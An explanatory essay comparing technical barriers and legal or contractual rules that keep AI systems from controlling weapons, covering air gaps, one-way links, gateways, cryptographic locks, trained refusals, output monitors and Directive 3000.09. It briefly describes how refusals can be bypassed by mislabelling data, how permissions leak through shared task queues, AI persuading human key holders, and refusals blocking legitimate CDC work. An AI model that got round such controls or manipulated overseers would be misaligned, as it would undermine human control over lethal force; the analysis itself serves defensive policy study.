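# Architectural and policy prohibitions on AI access to weapons and military control systems

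## What it means for an AI system to be unable, or forbidden, to use a weapon

Armed forces use AI to sort intelligence, draft plans, propose targets and steer drones. Limits on what an AI system may do with a weapon come in two kinds. An *architectural prohibition* is built into hardware, networks or software permissions, so that the system has no working route to the weapon's controls. A *policy prohibition* is stated in a law, directive, contract, instruction or usage policy (the terms under which an AI company lets customers use its model), and it works only if someone obeys or enforces it.

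Architectural and policy prohibitions both act on a *control path*, the chain of connections and permissions through which a command reaches a weapon or military system. For an armed drone, the path might run from an officer's screen through a message server, a ground control station and a radio link to the aircraft, then to the circuit that releases the bomb. Engineers can put a barrier at any of these links, and a rule can bind any of the people who operate them.

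The question became pressing once commercial AI models entered the classified networks that the US military uses to plan and run operations. *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies to Deploy Capabilities*, a release from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), names eight companies whose AI is to run on those networks. It also reports that staff deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents in five months on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform.

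### How an AI agent acts

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a model that a surrounding program has connected to tools, such as a search engine, a database or a messaging system. The program gives the model a list of tools and the inputs each one takes. The model answers with a line of text that names a tool and fills in the inputs. The program then runs the tool under some user account and returns the result to the model, which produces its next line. This loop can repeat hundreds of times without human involvement. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit between the AI company Anthropic and the government, Anthropic's model Claude can work as an agent once it has tools, and the risk from its mistakes rises when few people supervise it.

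What an agent can do therefore depends on its tools and accounts. The same model that uses a search tool to run searches could issue launch orders if it were given a tool that posts orders to a fire-control computer. Military planners want agents that work close to the use of weapons. In its AI strategy memorandum, the Department of War (2026) set up a project to develop agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

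### One prohibition, stated six ways

Suppose an operations staff uses an AI planning assistant. It reads reports, keeps track of aircraft and munitions, and drafts strike plans for officers to approve. The commanders decide that the assistant must not release a weapon, and they can state that rule in at least six ways.

| Form of the prohibition | Who can change it | How quickly | What a breach looks like | Who would notice |
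|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law or directive | Congress; for a directive, a senior official | Months or years for a law, one signature for a directive | A strike like any other, minus the human decision that the rule requires | Lawyers, inspectors and auditors, mostly afterwards |
| Contract term | The vendor and the military, together | Days, if they agree | Staff put the assistant to a use that the contract excludes | The military; the vendor only if it can see the use |
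| Trained refusal | The developer, or anyone else able to retrain the model | As long as it takes to train and test a new version | The assistant writes the release command instead of declining | Whoever reads its output |
| Software permission | A system administrator | Minutes | A valid command from an account that should not have the right to send it | Security staff who read the logs |
| Missing network connection | Anyone able to install a cable, radio or gateway | Hours to months | Traffic between two systems that should share none | Network inspectors, if they look |
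| Physical lock with a human-held key | The people who build and maintain the weapon | Months or years across an arsenal | A forced lock, a copied key, or a key turned without orders | The crew, usually at once |

A law is the slowest of the policy forms to change, but how firmly it binds depends on its wording. Congress addressed AI and nuclear weapons in the defence act for 2025, which says that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions, as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. But AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* shows that the provision is headed "Sense of Congress", a form that Congress uses to express a view and that by itself creates no enforceable duty.

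A directive is easier to replace. The main American one, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect with the approval of one official, the deputy secretary, and cancelled the 2012 version. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so a planning assistant that only drafts documents would probably fall outside it until someone connected it to a launcher. A breach might also go unnoticed. Three of ten officials on military AI projects told congressional auditors that they did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

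Some real contracts contain terms like those in the example. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's military contracts exclude any use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". Such terms can change quickly. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) shows that the company reached its agreement on 27 February and had added new language on surveillance by 2 March. That change tightened the limit, but two parties could loosen a limit just as quickly if both wanted to.

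A vendor may struggle to detect a breach of its usage policy. On the facts before the court, Anthropic's policy for its military customer was "a purely contractual limit", and the company had no technical means to enforce it and no direct view of how the military used the model. Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that even when a contractor discovers a breach, its remedy is a dispute process that ends months or years after the contested use, and terminating the contract does not undo what has already happened. On this account, a vendor's real power to enforce its policy lies in any technical controls it keeps after handing over the model.

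A *trained refusal*, a model's learned tendency to decline certain requests, is, or at least appears to be, one such control. The developer shows the model many examples during training until it is likely, but not certain, to decline. An unusual wording or a misleading context can still lead the model to produce the forbidden command, and if the control path is open, the command will be transmitted.

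Refusals are hard to switch off in the field. The court found that Claude models don't change once deployed, that Anthropic can neither alter nor shut them down on military systems, and that changing one means training a new model to replace it. However, the Department of War's memorandum calls for the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Each new model has its own learned refusals, so someone has to test them again. Refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners arranged a suitable version. Such incidents give customers a good reason to ask for looser refusals.

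Output filters belong in the same category as trained refusals. A filter is a separate program that reads a model's inputs or outputs and flags or stops what it classifies as harmful. It counts as a barrier only if it can stop what it flags. The court order describes safeguards on commercial Claude that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene, which makes them a fallible barrier. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has a monitor that cannot intervene and only logs risk scores, which Anthropic cannot read.

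A *software permission* is enforced on the weapon's side of the connection. An administrator denies the assistant's account the right to call the release function, so any release command the assistant writes has no effect. Administrators can block access quickly. After President Trump ordered federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products, the government's personnel office announced that it had blocked access to Claude with immediate effect, and within days the leadership of the Department of Homeland Security had ordered firewall blocks. An administrator can remove a block just as quickly. Another weakness is that permissions belong to accounts, so an assistant that runs under an officer's login has the officer's rights, even if no one intended it to have them.

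If two systems share no network connection (an *air gap*), commands cannot pass between them, so no account has any access rights to misuse. A gap can also be partial. OpenAI's agreement allows only cloud deployment and excludes *edge deployment*, which means running a model on the device itself, such as a drone. That removes one route to a weapon but leaves open any radio link between the drone and the data centre. There is pressure to bridge gaps of every sort, because a planning assistant is more useful to its staff the more systems it can read. The Department of War's memorandum orders the services to catalogue their system interfaces and calls for faster data access across networks of different classification. A connection installed to bring in data may also be able to transmit commands.

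The best-known physical locks of this sort are those on nuclear weapons, where a *coded lock* (officially a permissive action link) prevents arming until someone enters the right code. On the drone in the example, the lock could simply be a switch in the release circuit that stays open until a crew member turns a key. Removing such locks requires working on each weapon with tools, which is slow and hard to hide, but they are designed to be unlocked, and that takes seconds. The lock therefore stops the assistant from releasing the weapon alone, but the assistant could still give the key holder a reason to turn the key.

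### From rules to barriers, and back

The six forms can be ranked roughly by how well they would still prevent a release if everyone stopped caring about the prohibition tomorrow. The law and the contract would prevent nothing. Trained refusals and filters sit in the middle, since they would stop some commands and let others through. A software permission would hold until an administrator changed it, and the air gap and the lock would keep working until someone made the effort to defeat them.

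Safety engineers have a similar ranking. *MIL-STD-882E*, the US military's standard for system safety, lists ways of dealing with a hazard from most to least effective. Eliminating the hazard through design comes first, followed by design changes that reduce the risk, engineered safety devices and warning devices. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and programmes should avoid relying on these alone where an accident could kill. No amount of doctrine or training allows a programme to classify a hazard as eliminated.

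The standard's ranking is good support for preferring barriers as protection against error, since it deals with mishaps, which the standard defines as unintentional. The ranking was not meant to cover an official who decides to remove the barrier, and in that case a statute might well last longer than a firewall.

In practice, architectural and policy prohibitions depend on each other. Rules can require technical barriers. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* requires weapon hardware and software to have appropriate anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity. A Senate committee's draft, summarised in Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, would add means of intervention and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. The firewall blocks of February and March 2026 also began with a presidential post on social media.

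Technical barriers also depend on policy, because a barrier lasts only while someone is forbidden to remove it. The Department of War's memorandum creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive non-statutory requirements. The memorandum is aimed at bureaucratic barriers, such as slow approvals and limits on data sharing. But if an air gap exists only because a departmental instruction requires it, that requirement is also non-statutory, and the board could presumably waive it. The board could not waive an air gap required by statute, even if the two gaps were technically identical.

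### Access and influence

An AI system has *access* to a control when its output can operate that control, and *influence* when its output changes what the person at the control does. The six prohibitions in the example restrict only access. Even with all six in force, the planning assistant can still put the wrong building at the top of a target list, and an officer with full authority can still order the strike. Software designed to influence a person's decisions by proposing targets, plans or assessments is called a *decision-support system*.

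The line between being unable to use a weapon and being forbidden to use one is less sharp than it looks, and *MIL-STD-882E* offers a way to grade the cases in between. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* notes that the standard's process extends to hazards from AI and autonomous weapons. The standard sorts software into five categories by its degree of control. The highest category covers software that runs hazardous hardware with no chance for anyone to detect a fault and step in. "Influential" software, near the bottom, gives an operator safety-related information, but the operator does not have to act on it to avoid an accident. The second-highest category includes both software that controls hardware directly and software that only displays information on which an operator must act immediately to prevent an accident, even though such a display may have no control path to anything.

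A display moves up the scale when its user lacks time and independent checks. The same reasoning applies to the planning assistant, although the categories were written for accidents, not targeting. The assistant's proposal is one input among several if an officer has a day to compare it with other intelligence, but it comes close to being the decision if the officer has two minutes and no other source, even though a human still completes the command.

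Lawmakers have begun to write rules for AI's influence on military decisions as well as its access to weapons. *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that a House draft of the annual defence bill would require Pentagon guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions on the use of force. That wording would cover a planning assistant that the directive on autonomous weapons leaves out. It is hard to see how a technical barrier could replace the guidelines, since an assistant cut off from the officer it advises could no longer be used.

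## The case for making access technically impossible

A law against releasing a weapon without human approval works mainly by threatening punishment after the release, whereas leaving out the cable that would carry the release command prevents it. The case for architectural prohibitions starts from this difference, which the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig (1999) described for the early internet in *The Law of the Horse*. Lessig sorted the constraints on behaviour into law, social norms, market prices and architecture, meaning the physical world as people find it or have made it. Law and norms mostly threaten a later penalty, while architecture acts at once: "one doesn't walk through a brick wall only to be punished later on". Online, code serves as architecture because software and hardware determine whether a visitor needs a password or leaves a trace.

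Lessig was writing about pornography filters and copyright, and he worried about code at least as much as he admired it. But the distinction between legal penalties and technical constraints matters more for weapons. A penalty cannot undo a strike, and the threat of punishment can deter only the people around an AI system, since a court cannot jail the system itself.

A barrier on the weapon's side also works the same way whether the model behind it is well trained, badly trained or controlled by an intruder. The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro stress this in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They accept that training models towards human preferences is useful, but think it inadequate against an adversary because it makes bad behaviour rarer without removing it. A barrier also doesn't rely on the operator to follow the rules, so it holds even if an officer is tired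 or careless, or has an unlawful order from a superior.

Engineers can inspect a technical barrier before anyone relies on it. They can list every cable, account and permission between the AI assistant and the weapon, then try to send a forbidden command through each. Tests of a model only sample its behaviour, so even ten thousand correct refusals don't guarantee that it will refuse the next forbidden command.

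The last argument is that a technical barrier can be harder than a rule to set aside under pressure. In a crisis, a commander can waive a rule with one telephone call, but connecting two separate networks takes equipment, technicians and probably hours, during which someone may question the decision. This argument supports separate networks and physical locks much better than access lists, because an administrator can change a software permission almost as fast as a commander can waive a rule.

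### How engineers build the barriers

The most direct way to keep the planning assistant from releasing a weapon is to leave its network unconnected to the one that controls weapons. Engineers first look for every path between the two, including easily forgotten ones such as shared storage, remote-support lines, and a technician's laptop that plugs into both. They remove each path and then check that nobody has restored it. Staff who still need to move data carry it across on a drive, but the drive is also a connection, and malware has spread between networks on such drives before.

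A one-way data link lets the assistant receive information but not send any. In the optical version, a fibre connects a light source on the sending side to a light detector on the receiving side. The receiving side has no light source, so no software there can send anything back. Most network programs need the other end to confirm receipt, so engineers put a small relay program at each end to simulate the other side's responses. The sender also adds spare data so that the receiver can repair errors without a retransmission. For the planning assistant, the link should run from the aircraft and munitions systems to the assistant. If it is installed backwards, the assistant can send commands to those systems but cannot receive data from them.

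When the assistant has to send requests, such as one for a tanker aircraft, engineers put a gateway between it and the receiving system and give the gateway a short list of permitted functions. The gateway checks which account sent the request, whether the requested function is on the list, and whether the inputs fall within set ranges. If the request passes, the gateway writes a new message instead of forwarding the assistant's text. It rejects everything else. If weapon release isn't on the list, the gateway contains no code that could produce a release message.

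Permission lists tend to fail indirectly. Suppose an AI assistant is allowed to post tasks to a shared queue, and another program with the right to release weapons carries out whatever tasks it finds there. The assistant can then release weapons, although no list gives it that right. Reviewers therefore have to trace each permission through every downstream program, and do so again whenever someone installs a new one.

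A lock at the weapon avoids most of this tracing, because it sits where all the paths meet. Besides the keyed switch and the coded lock, engineers can build a cryptographic version, which works like this:

1. An officer carries a small device that holds a secret number, the private key. The weapon's computer holds a matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot create one.
2. The device signs an order that contains the target, a time window and a serial number valid for a single use.
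3. The weapon checks the signature and refuses any order that someone has altered, delayed or sent twice.

The officer's device needs its own screen. If the officer read the order on the assistant's display, a faulty or hostile assistant could show one target and submit another. A key also doesn't prevent the assistant from persuading the officer to sign. Tegmark and Omohundro expect advanced AI to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail, so they don't want small groups of humans to hold such power either.

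Finally, a developer can control where the model runs. A trained model is a large file of numbers, its weights, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run it. If the developer keeps the weights in a data centre and answers requests over a network, each request passes through machines that the developer can program to log it, refuse it or stop answering altogether. The developer can't do this with a copy that runs aboard a drone. This kind of control also restricts only one company's model, so someone could still connect a different model to the weapon.

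### Limits that come with a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that dangerous machines should run only software that comes with a mathematical proof of its safety. People would specify what the machine must never do, and an AI system would write the program and a proof that the program meets the specification. A small checker in tamper-resistant hardware would verify the proof, and the machine would not run without a valid one. The AI would not help write the checker. The scheme is practical because checking a proof is far easier than finding one, and the checker can be short (one public example is about 300 lines long).

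They wanted nuclear weapons and biological laboratories secured first, and counted military drones among the devices that need provable hardware. Their simplest example of such hardware is a lock that opens if and only if someone uses the correct key.

The argument for insisting on proof relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Suppose the axioms describe a weapon's control computer, and the statement is that the computer never releases the weapon without a valid key. If the statement has no proof, it must be false in some case that fits the description. Because a computer has finitely many states, that case is an actual sequence of steps that ends in a release without a valid key, and a capable enough attacker may find it.

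Such a proof covers the computer only as its designers described it. If they left out a maintenance port, they can prove the lock secure and still lose the weapon to someone who plugs into the port. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), a survey older than the proposal, quotes a related doubt from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that a proof about a real-world system rests on current physics and might lose its relevance when our understanding of physics changes. Goertzel was discussing proofs that a whole general-purpose AI is safe, and for those the doubt is serious. A gateway with a dozen permitted functions is much easier to verify. Tegmark and Omohundro thought neural networks too messy for formal verification and expected the proofs to cover other kinds of software.

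In 2023 they conceded that AI could not yet verify code without human help, but they expected that to change soon. AI systems have since written machine-checked proofs of major theorems, so limited proving ability is no longer a good reason to dismiss the idea. Specifying what to prove is still hard. The rule "no release without a valid signature" is easy to express in logic, but "no strike on civilians" is not, because it depends on facts about the world that no control computer has. Proof is therefore better suited to locks and gateways than to judgements about targets.

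### OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War

The safeguards that OpenAI announced for its military work in 2026 rely mostly on control over where the model runs, and they include no proofs. In its account of the agreement, published on 28 February, OpenAI described a cloud-only deployment surrounded by safety software that it runs itself. That software includes classifiers that act as filters, which OpenAI can update after deployment. Engineers with security clearances work alongside government staff, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". The company also said it would not supply models without safety training.

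It presented this as an improvement on rivals that had loosened their models' guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. The findings of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California support the comparison, at least for Anthropic, whose limits on military use were contractual and whose monitoring software on those systems could not intervene.

The contract wording that OpenAI published is looser than the company's summary of it. OpenAI lists "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" among its red lines. The contract allows "all lawful purposes" and says the system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons" in cases "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause does not forbid the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where no rule requires human control.

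OpenAI says the department could not shrink the prohibition by changing its policy later, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today. The published text only partly supports this. It gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 25 January 2023, but in a sentence about testing. The clause on human control has no date.

The amendment of 2 March dealt with surveillance. It ruled out deliberate tracking of Americans, including through purchased data, and the department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use the service. None of the new language that OpenAI published concerns weapons. OpenAI had also announced its technical barriers before the two sides had agreed on what they were. In the week of the amendment, Connie LaRossa, who leads OpenAI's policy on US national security, said that the terms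 of the safeguards "are still being negotiated", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. The article also reported a three-month period for settling questions such as the technical safety mechanisms.

### Does an autonomous weapon need a model on board?

OpenAI makes one claim that a reader can test without seeing the contract. It argues that its cloud deployment could not power fully autonomous weapons, "as this would require edge deployment". Consider a drone that carries no AI model at all:

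1. The drone's camera sends images over a satellite link to a ground station, which forwards them to a data centre.
2. A program there passes the images to the model, with an instruction to find a certain type of truck.
3. The model answers with a line of text that names a targeting tool and fills in one truck's coordinates.
4. The program runs the tool, which sends the coordinates back over the link.
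5. The drone's autopilot, which is ordinary navigation software, flies to the coordinates and releases the weapon.

Unless an officer reviews the coordinates before the tool sends them, a model in a data centre picks the target and the drone strikes it without a person having had the chance to decide. In principles published in July 2026, OpenAI rejects systems that "autonomously identify, select, and engage targets" without appropriate human authorisation and human-set limits. The drone in this example could be such a system even though the model runs entirely in the cloud.

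Distance adds a delay when a remote model sends target coordinates to a drone. A signal through a high-orbit satellite takes about a quarter of a second in each direction. If the model needs two and a half seconds to answer, the coordinates are three seconds out of date when they reach the drone, and a truck moving at 20 metres per second has travelled 60 metres. The drone would need simple tracking software to find the truck again, but a parked truck or a building would still be at those coordinates.

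So the claim is wrong about autonomous weapons in general but right about an important group of them. Cloud-only deployment prevents OpenAI's model from choosing or changing a target once the link is lost. Enemies jam links, and armed forces want edge deployment in large part because it lets a weapon keep hunting without one. The restriction also rules out tasks where a three-second delay is too long, such as shooting down an incoming missile. It also gives the company an off switch, because drones that depend on the data centre get no new targets from the model when the data centre stops responding.

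The off switch doesn't cancel targets that the drone has already received. If the drone loses its link, its autopilot, which OpenAI does not control, determines whether it turns back or finishes the strike.

A model with a remote or limited role can still be on the control path. In February 2026 the Pentagon chose two of OpenAI's partner companies to compete in developing voice-controlled software for drone swarms. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) quotes people who say OpenAI's technology would only turn commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions and would have no part in targeting authority or weapons integration. Even with that real restriction, if the model mistranslates an order to hold as an order to advance, the drones will advance unless someone checks the translation first.

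OpenAI also publishes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. CSET's *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025) notes that the US military and its contractors were strongly interested in them because they work offline and users can customise them. A cloud-only agreement does not stop a contractor from loading one of these models onto a drone, though the agreement itself supplies different models.

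### "Safety theater"

OpenAI concludes that its models cannot end up powering autonomous weapons because it combines cloud deployment with its safety software, the contract, existing law and its own staff. For the drone described above, the safeguards other than cloud deployment would have to prevent that use.

In an internal memo that leaked in March 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called such approaches in military settings "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". The Decoder reports the technical reasons, which are that a model has no information about whether a human will review its answer or whether its data came from Americans or foreigners, and that refusals are unreliable. A user can often defeat them just by misdescribing the data. Amodei was a competitor whose own negotiations had just collapsed, and he soon apologised for the memo, which even sympathisers had criticised,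 as Fortune (2026) reported. His percentages are a guess, but the technical reasons are easy to check against the drone example.

A request for a truck's coordinates looks the same to a model in a data centre whether an officer will study the answer or a program will pass it straight to the autopilot. A classifier that reads only the model's traffic cannot tell these uses apart either, though one is permitted and the other forbidden. A user could also label the images as a training exercise. Classifiers would still catch some misuse, such as a long run of requests that plainly describe live strikes, and OpenAI can improve them as it learns, but the traffic they read does not show how an answer is used.

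OpenAI's engineers might see what happens inside combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations. Contract documents that the government released after a lawsuit allow the company's staff to work there to help government employees use the system, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). In its public account, OpenAI does not say that these staff can halt an operation, but it does say that it could terminate the contract after a violation.

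OpenAI's own policy has also moved away from rules that a barrier in the cloud could enforce. According to the July principles, appropriate human judgement "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action", and OpenAI does not categorically disallow targeting. People must make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and the other conditions of use. This standard may be sensible, but someone has to judge whether each deployment meets it. Broadband Breakfast reported that, in a statement issued with the principles, the company repeated that its contracts do not allow its technology to be used to direct autonomous weapons.

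The cloud-only restriction prevents a model from acting without a network link, so calling it "safety theater" is too harsh. But Amodei has the stronger argument on whether a human decides. A human-held key at the weapon would settle that question, but a software vendor cannot install one.

### Rigid, hidden and removable

Another objection to barriers, whichever company is involved, is that they are rigid. A court can excuse someone from a contract because of a mistake or because performance has become impossible, but code enforces the term regardless, as Lessig observed. Code can also block more than intended. An air gap that keeps the planning assistant from releasing weapons also keeps it from seeing where friendly aircraft are, which could also cause deaths.

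Lessig's remedy was to prefer the narrowest design that does the job. To keep children off adult websites, a browser could signal only that its user is a child, instead of sending an identity certificate that might also reveal the user's name and citizenship. By the same reasoning, a one-way link is better than a full air gap if the assistant needs aircraft positions, and a gateway is better than either if it must also request tankers. Each more useful connection gives engineers more to get wrong. Even a narrow design will be somewhat rigid. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest hardware that erases its keys when it detects tampering, and they admit that an attacker could trigger this deliberately to disable a device.

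Barriers are also hard for outsiders to see. Lessig gave the example of a chat room that admitted only 23 people. Users would probably take the limit for a fact of nature, although a programmer had picked the number. A government that regulates through code can likewise avoid the political consequences of its choices. Secrecy makes this worse for weapons. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section in the 27 February version of OpenAI's contract before The Intercept received the document. Brianna Rosen objects in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that the two sides negotiated the safeguards in haste, behind closed doors and without congressional oversight.

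It can be hard to establish even whether a government asked for a safeguard to be weakened. One contract document called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, then retracted that hours later. OpenAI says it rejected the wording, and the Pentagon says no active contract contains it. They may well be right, but the public cannot check because the government blacked out the text under the same heading in the February contract.

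This weakens the claim that people can inspect a barrier before use, because only inspectors with clearances and access can do so. OpenAI accepts in its principles that oversight officials need such access in high-risk deployments, with audit logs where the risk warrants them. Outsiders would then have to trust the inspectors, which is still better than trusting the operator.

The most serious objection is that whoever owns a barrier can remove it. Dividing ownership helps. In a cloud-only deployment, the company holds the model and the military holds the weapon, so the military cannot put the model on a drone unless the company provides a copy. But it can connect the drone to another company's model. A lock on the weapon would stop every model, but the military would own the lock and could remove it. Tegmark and Omohundro propose also building the procedure for changing a barrier, such as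 a vote, into the hardware. Someone still has to choose the voters, and a government that builds its own weapons can leave that hardware out of the next batch.

Cloud-only deployment has the same weakness. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the agreement permits deployment only on "cloud networks", so the barrier rests on a contract term that the company and the department could rewrite. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) supports legislation on autonomous weapons and other high-risk military uses. A statute could forbid both the company and the department to remove the barrier, a restriction that neither can impose on the other through engineering.

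## The case for rules in military directives, law and agreements between states

A statute that forbids removing a barrier is itself a rule, and many military lawyers and officials would leave most other limits on AI to rules as well. Their main reason is that the lawfulness of an attack depends on facts that nobody can list in advance. The law of armed conflict forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. It also forbids attacks on soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Both tests depend on what the attacker knows at the time of the attack.

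Suppose engineers try to protect civilians by blocking a drone from releasing weapons within 200 metres of any school on its map. The block would stop the crew from destroying a rocket launcher that is firing on a town from beside an empty school. It would not protect a crowded market that opened last week 300 metres from the school. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they need broad standards, such as "reasonable care", that leave part of the decision to whoever faces the case.

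This is a good argument against trying to code the law of targeting, but a much weaker one against a keyed switch, which engineers can build without first deciding what counts as excessive harm.

Defenders of rules also want a person to remain responsible for an attack. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual places the legal duties in an attack on people, not weapons. If an officer must approve a strike, investigators can ask what the officer knew, and a court martial can punish recklessness. If a strike results from a gap in a permission list, the fault may be divided among a vendor, an administrator and a contractor who left years ago. But *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, warns that an organisation can leave a person in a complex system mainly to absorb the blame, with little control over the result. A rule that names a responsible officer is fair only if the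 officer has the time and information to decide.

Rules can address conduct that physical barriers do not prevent. An air gap does not stop a clerk from retyping an AI planning assistant's target list into a fire-control computer, and a keyed switch does not stop an officer from approving fifty targets in ten minutes without reading them. A rule can forbid both and require the training and staffing that make them less likely.

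Finally, a government can revise a rule publicly. When the Pentagon reissued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2023, it published the text, so critics could compare the old and new versions clause by clause. Nobody outside government can make that comparison for the oversight section of OpenAI's contract, because it is blacked out.

### When a breach becomes impossible

The British legal scholar Roger Brownsword makes a more philosophical case for rules. In *Lost in Translation* (2011) and *Law, Technology and Society* (2019), he examines what he calls technological management, in which an authority designs products, places or processes so that people cannot do what it disapproves of. A law gives people a reason not to do something, either that it is wrong or that they will regret it, while a design that leaves only one option gives them no reason.

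Brownsword thinks a moral community needs members who do the right thing because it is right, when they could have done otherwise. Once the wrong option is gone, nobody can tell a conscientious person from one who complies only because they have to, and neither gets practice in choosing. In *Digital Locks and the Automation of Virtue* (2010), the Canadian legal scholar Ian Kerr similarly worried that people surrounded by digital locks on films and music would lose the habit of moral judgement.

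Armed forces depend on soldiers checking orders for themselves, because soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful ones. A crew that trusts its software to block every unlawful strike may stop checking and let the software's mistakes through. Senators seem to share some of this concern about skills. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the U.S. Senate committee draft of the defence bill for fiscal 2027, lists a section on assessing how AI affects the skills troops retain.

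How far Brownsword's argument applies depends on whose choice the barrier removes. The school-map block restricts the crew, so the argument applies fully. An air gap between a planning assistant and a launcher restricts only the software and leaves officers' options intact. It arguably protects human judgement, because a person has to act before the launcher can fire. Brownsword also accepts technological management more readily when it protects the basic conditions of human life and agency. Few things threaten those conditions more than a nuclear launch, so a lock on launch is easy to defend by his own standard.

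### How Directive 3000.09 works

The most developed American rule on the subject is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It governs weapons from design and purchase through testing to use. It classifies them by what they do without a person, regardless of where the software runs.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a type of tank does not. Under these definitions, a drone that receives its targets from an AI model in a data centre would be autonomous if the operator had told the model only to find a certain type of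 truck. The directive therefore covers a case that OpenAI's ban on edge deployment does not.

| Example | Status under the directive | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a tank an operator picked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while the crew supervises | Autonomous, for local defence | No |
| Drone sent to destroy any tank of one model in a valley | Autonomous | Yes, twice |
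| Malware that chooses which enemy computers to disable | Outside the directive | No |
| Planning assistant that only drafts documents | Outside the directive | No |

The directive has excluded cyber capabilities since its original 2012 version. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office in charge of the policy, said that other policies already governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add them to the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). That reasoning is harder to accept now that AI agents exist, because they work through networks and accounts. The first military system an agent attacks without human approval could well be a computer, and the directive's review would not apply.

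The directive's central requirement is for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which it never defines. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the 2012 version, stresses that the policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each engagement. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* objects that the 2023 version still leaves the standard unclear.

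The vagueness is deliberate. In a 2018 paper for UN talks on these weapons, the United States called "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of human judgement suits every weapon and setting. For example, a crew can usually approve each shot when hunting one vehicle in a city, but not when defending a ship against a dozen missiles. But the department applying the standard also decides whether it has met it. An outsider could prove that a lock is missing, but would struggle to prove that judgement fell below an undefined level.

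The directive gives the phrase some content through its review, which works roughly as follows:

1. The organisation that wants the weapon determines whether it falls under an exemption. The main exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles or ships against objects such as missiles. The department's acquisition rules must require a written record of that determination.
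2. If no exemption applies, three officials must approve the weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They verify, among other things, that the weapon is designed to stay within the time and area its commander intends, and to stop or ask an operator if it can't. They also check that the design accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target, that test plans exist and that lawyers have done a preliminary review.
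3. Developers test the hardware and software under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts.
4. Before fielding, a second approval is needed, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the research official. The three now look at results. They verify that trained operators understand the controls, that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly, that a monitoring regime is in place and that the full legal review is complete.
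5. If the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures later change so much that the weapon falls outside its approval, both reviews start again.

Most of these checks would be hard to replace with a barrier, because a lock cannot determine whether an operator understands a display or whether test conditions were realistic. The review also comes before the weapon is produced in large numbers, when changing the design is still cheap.

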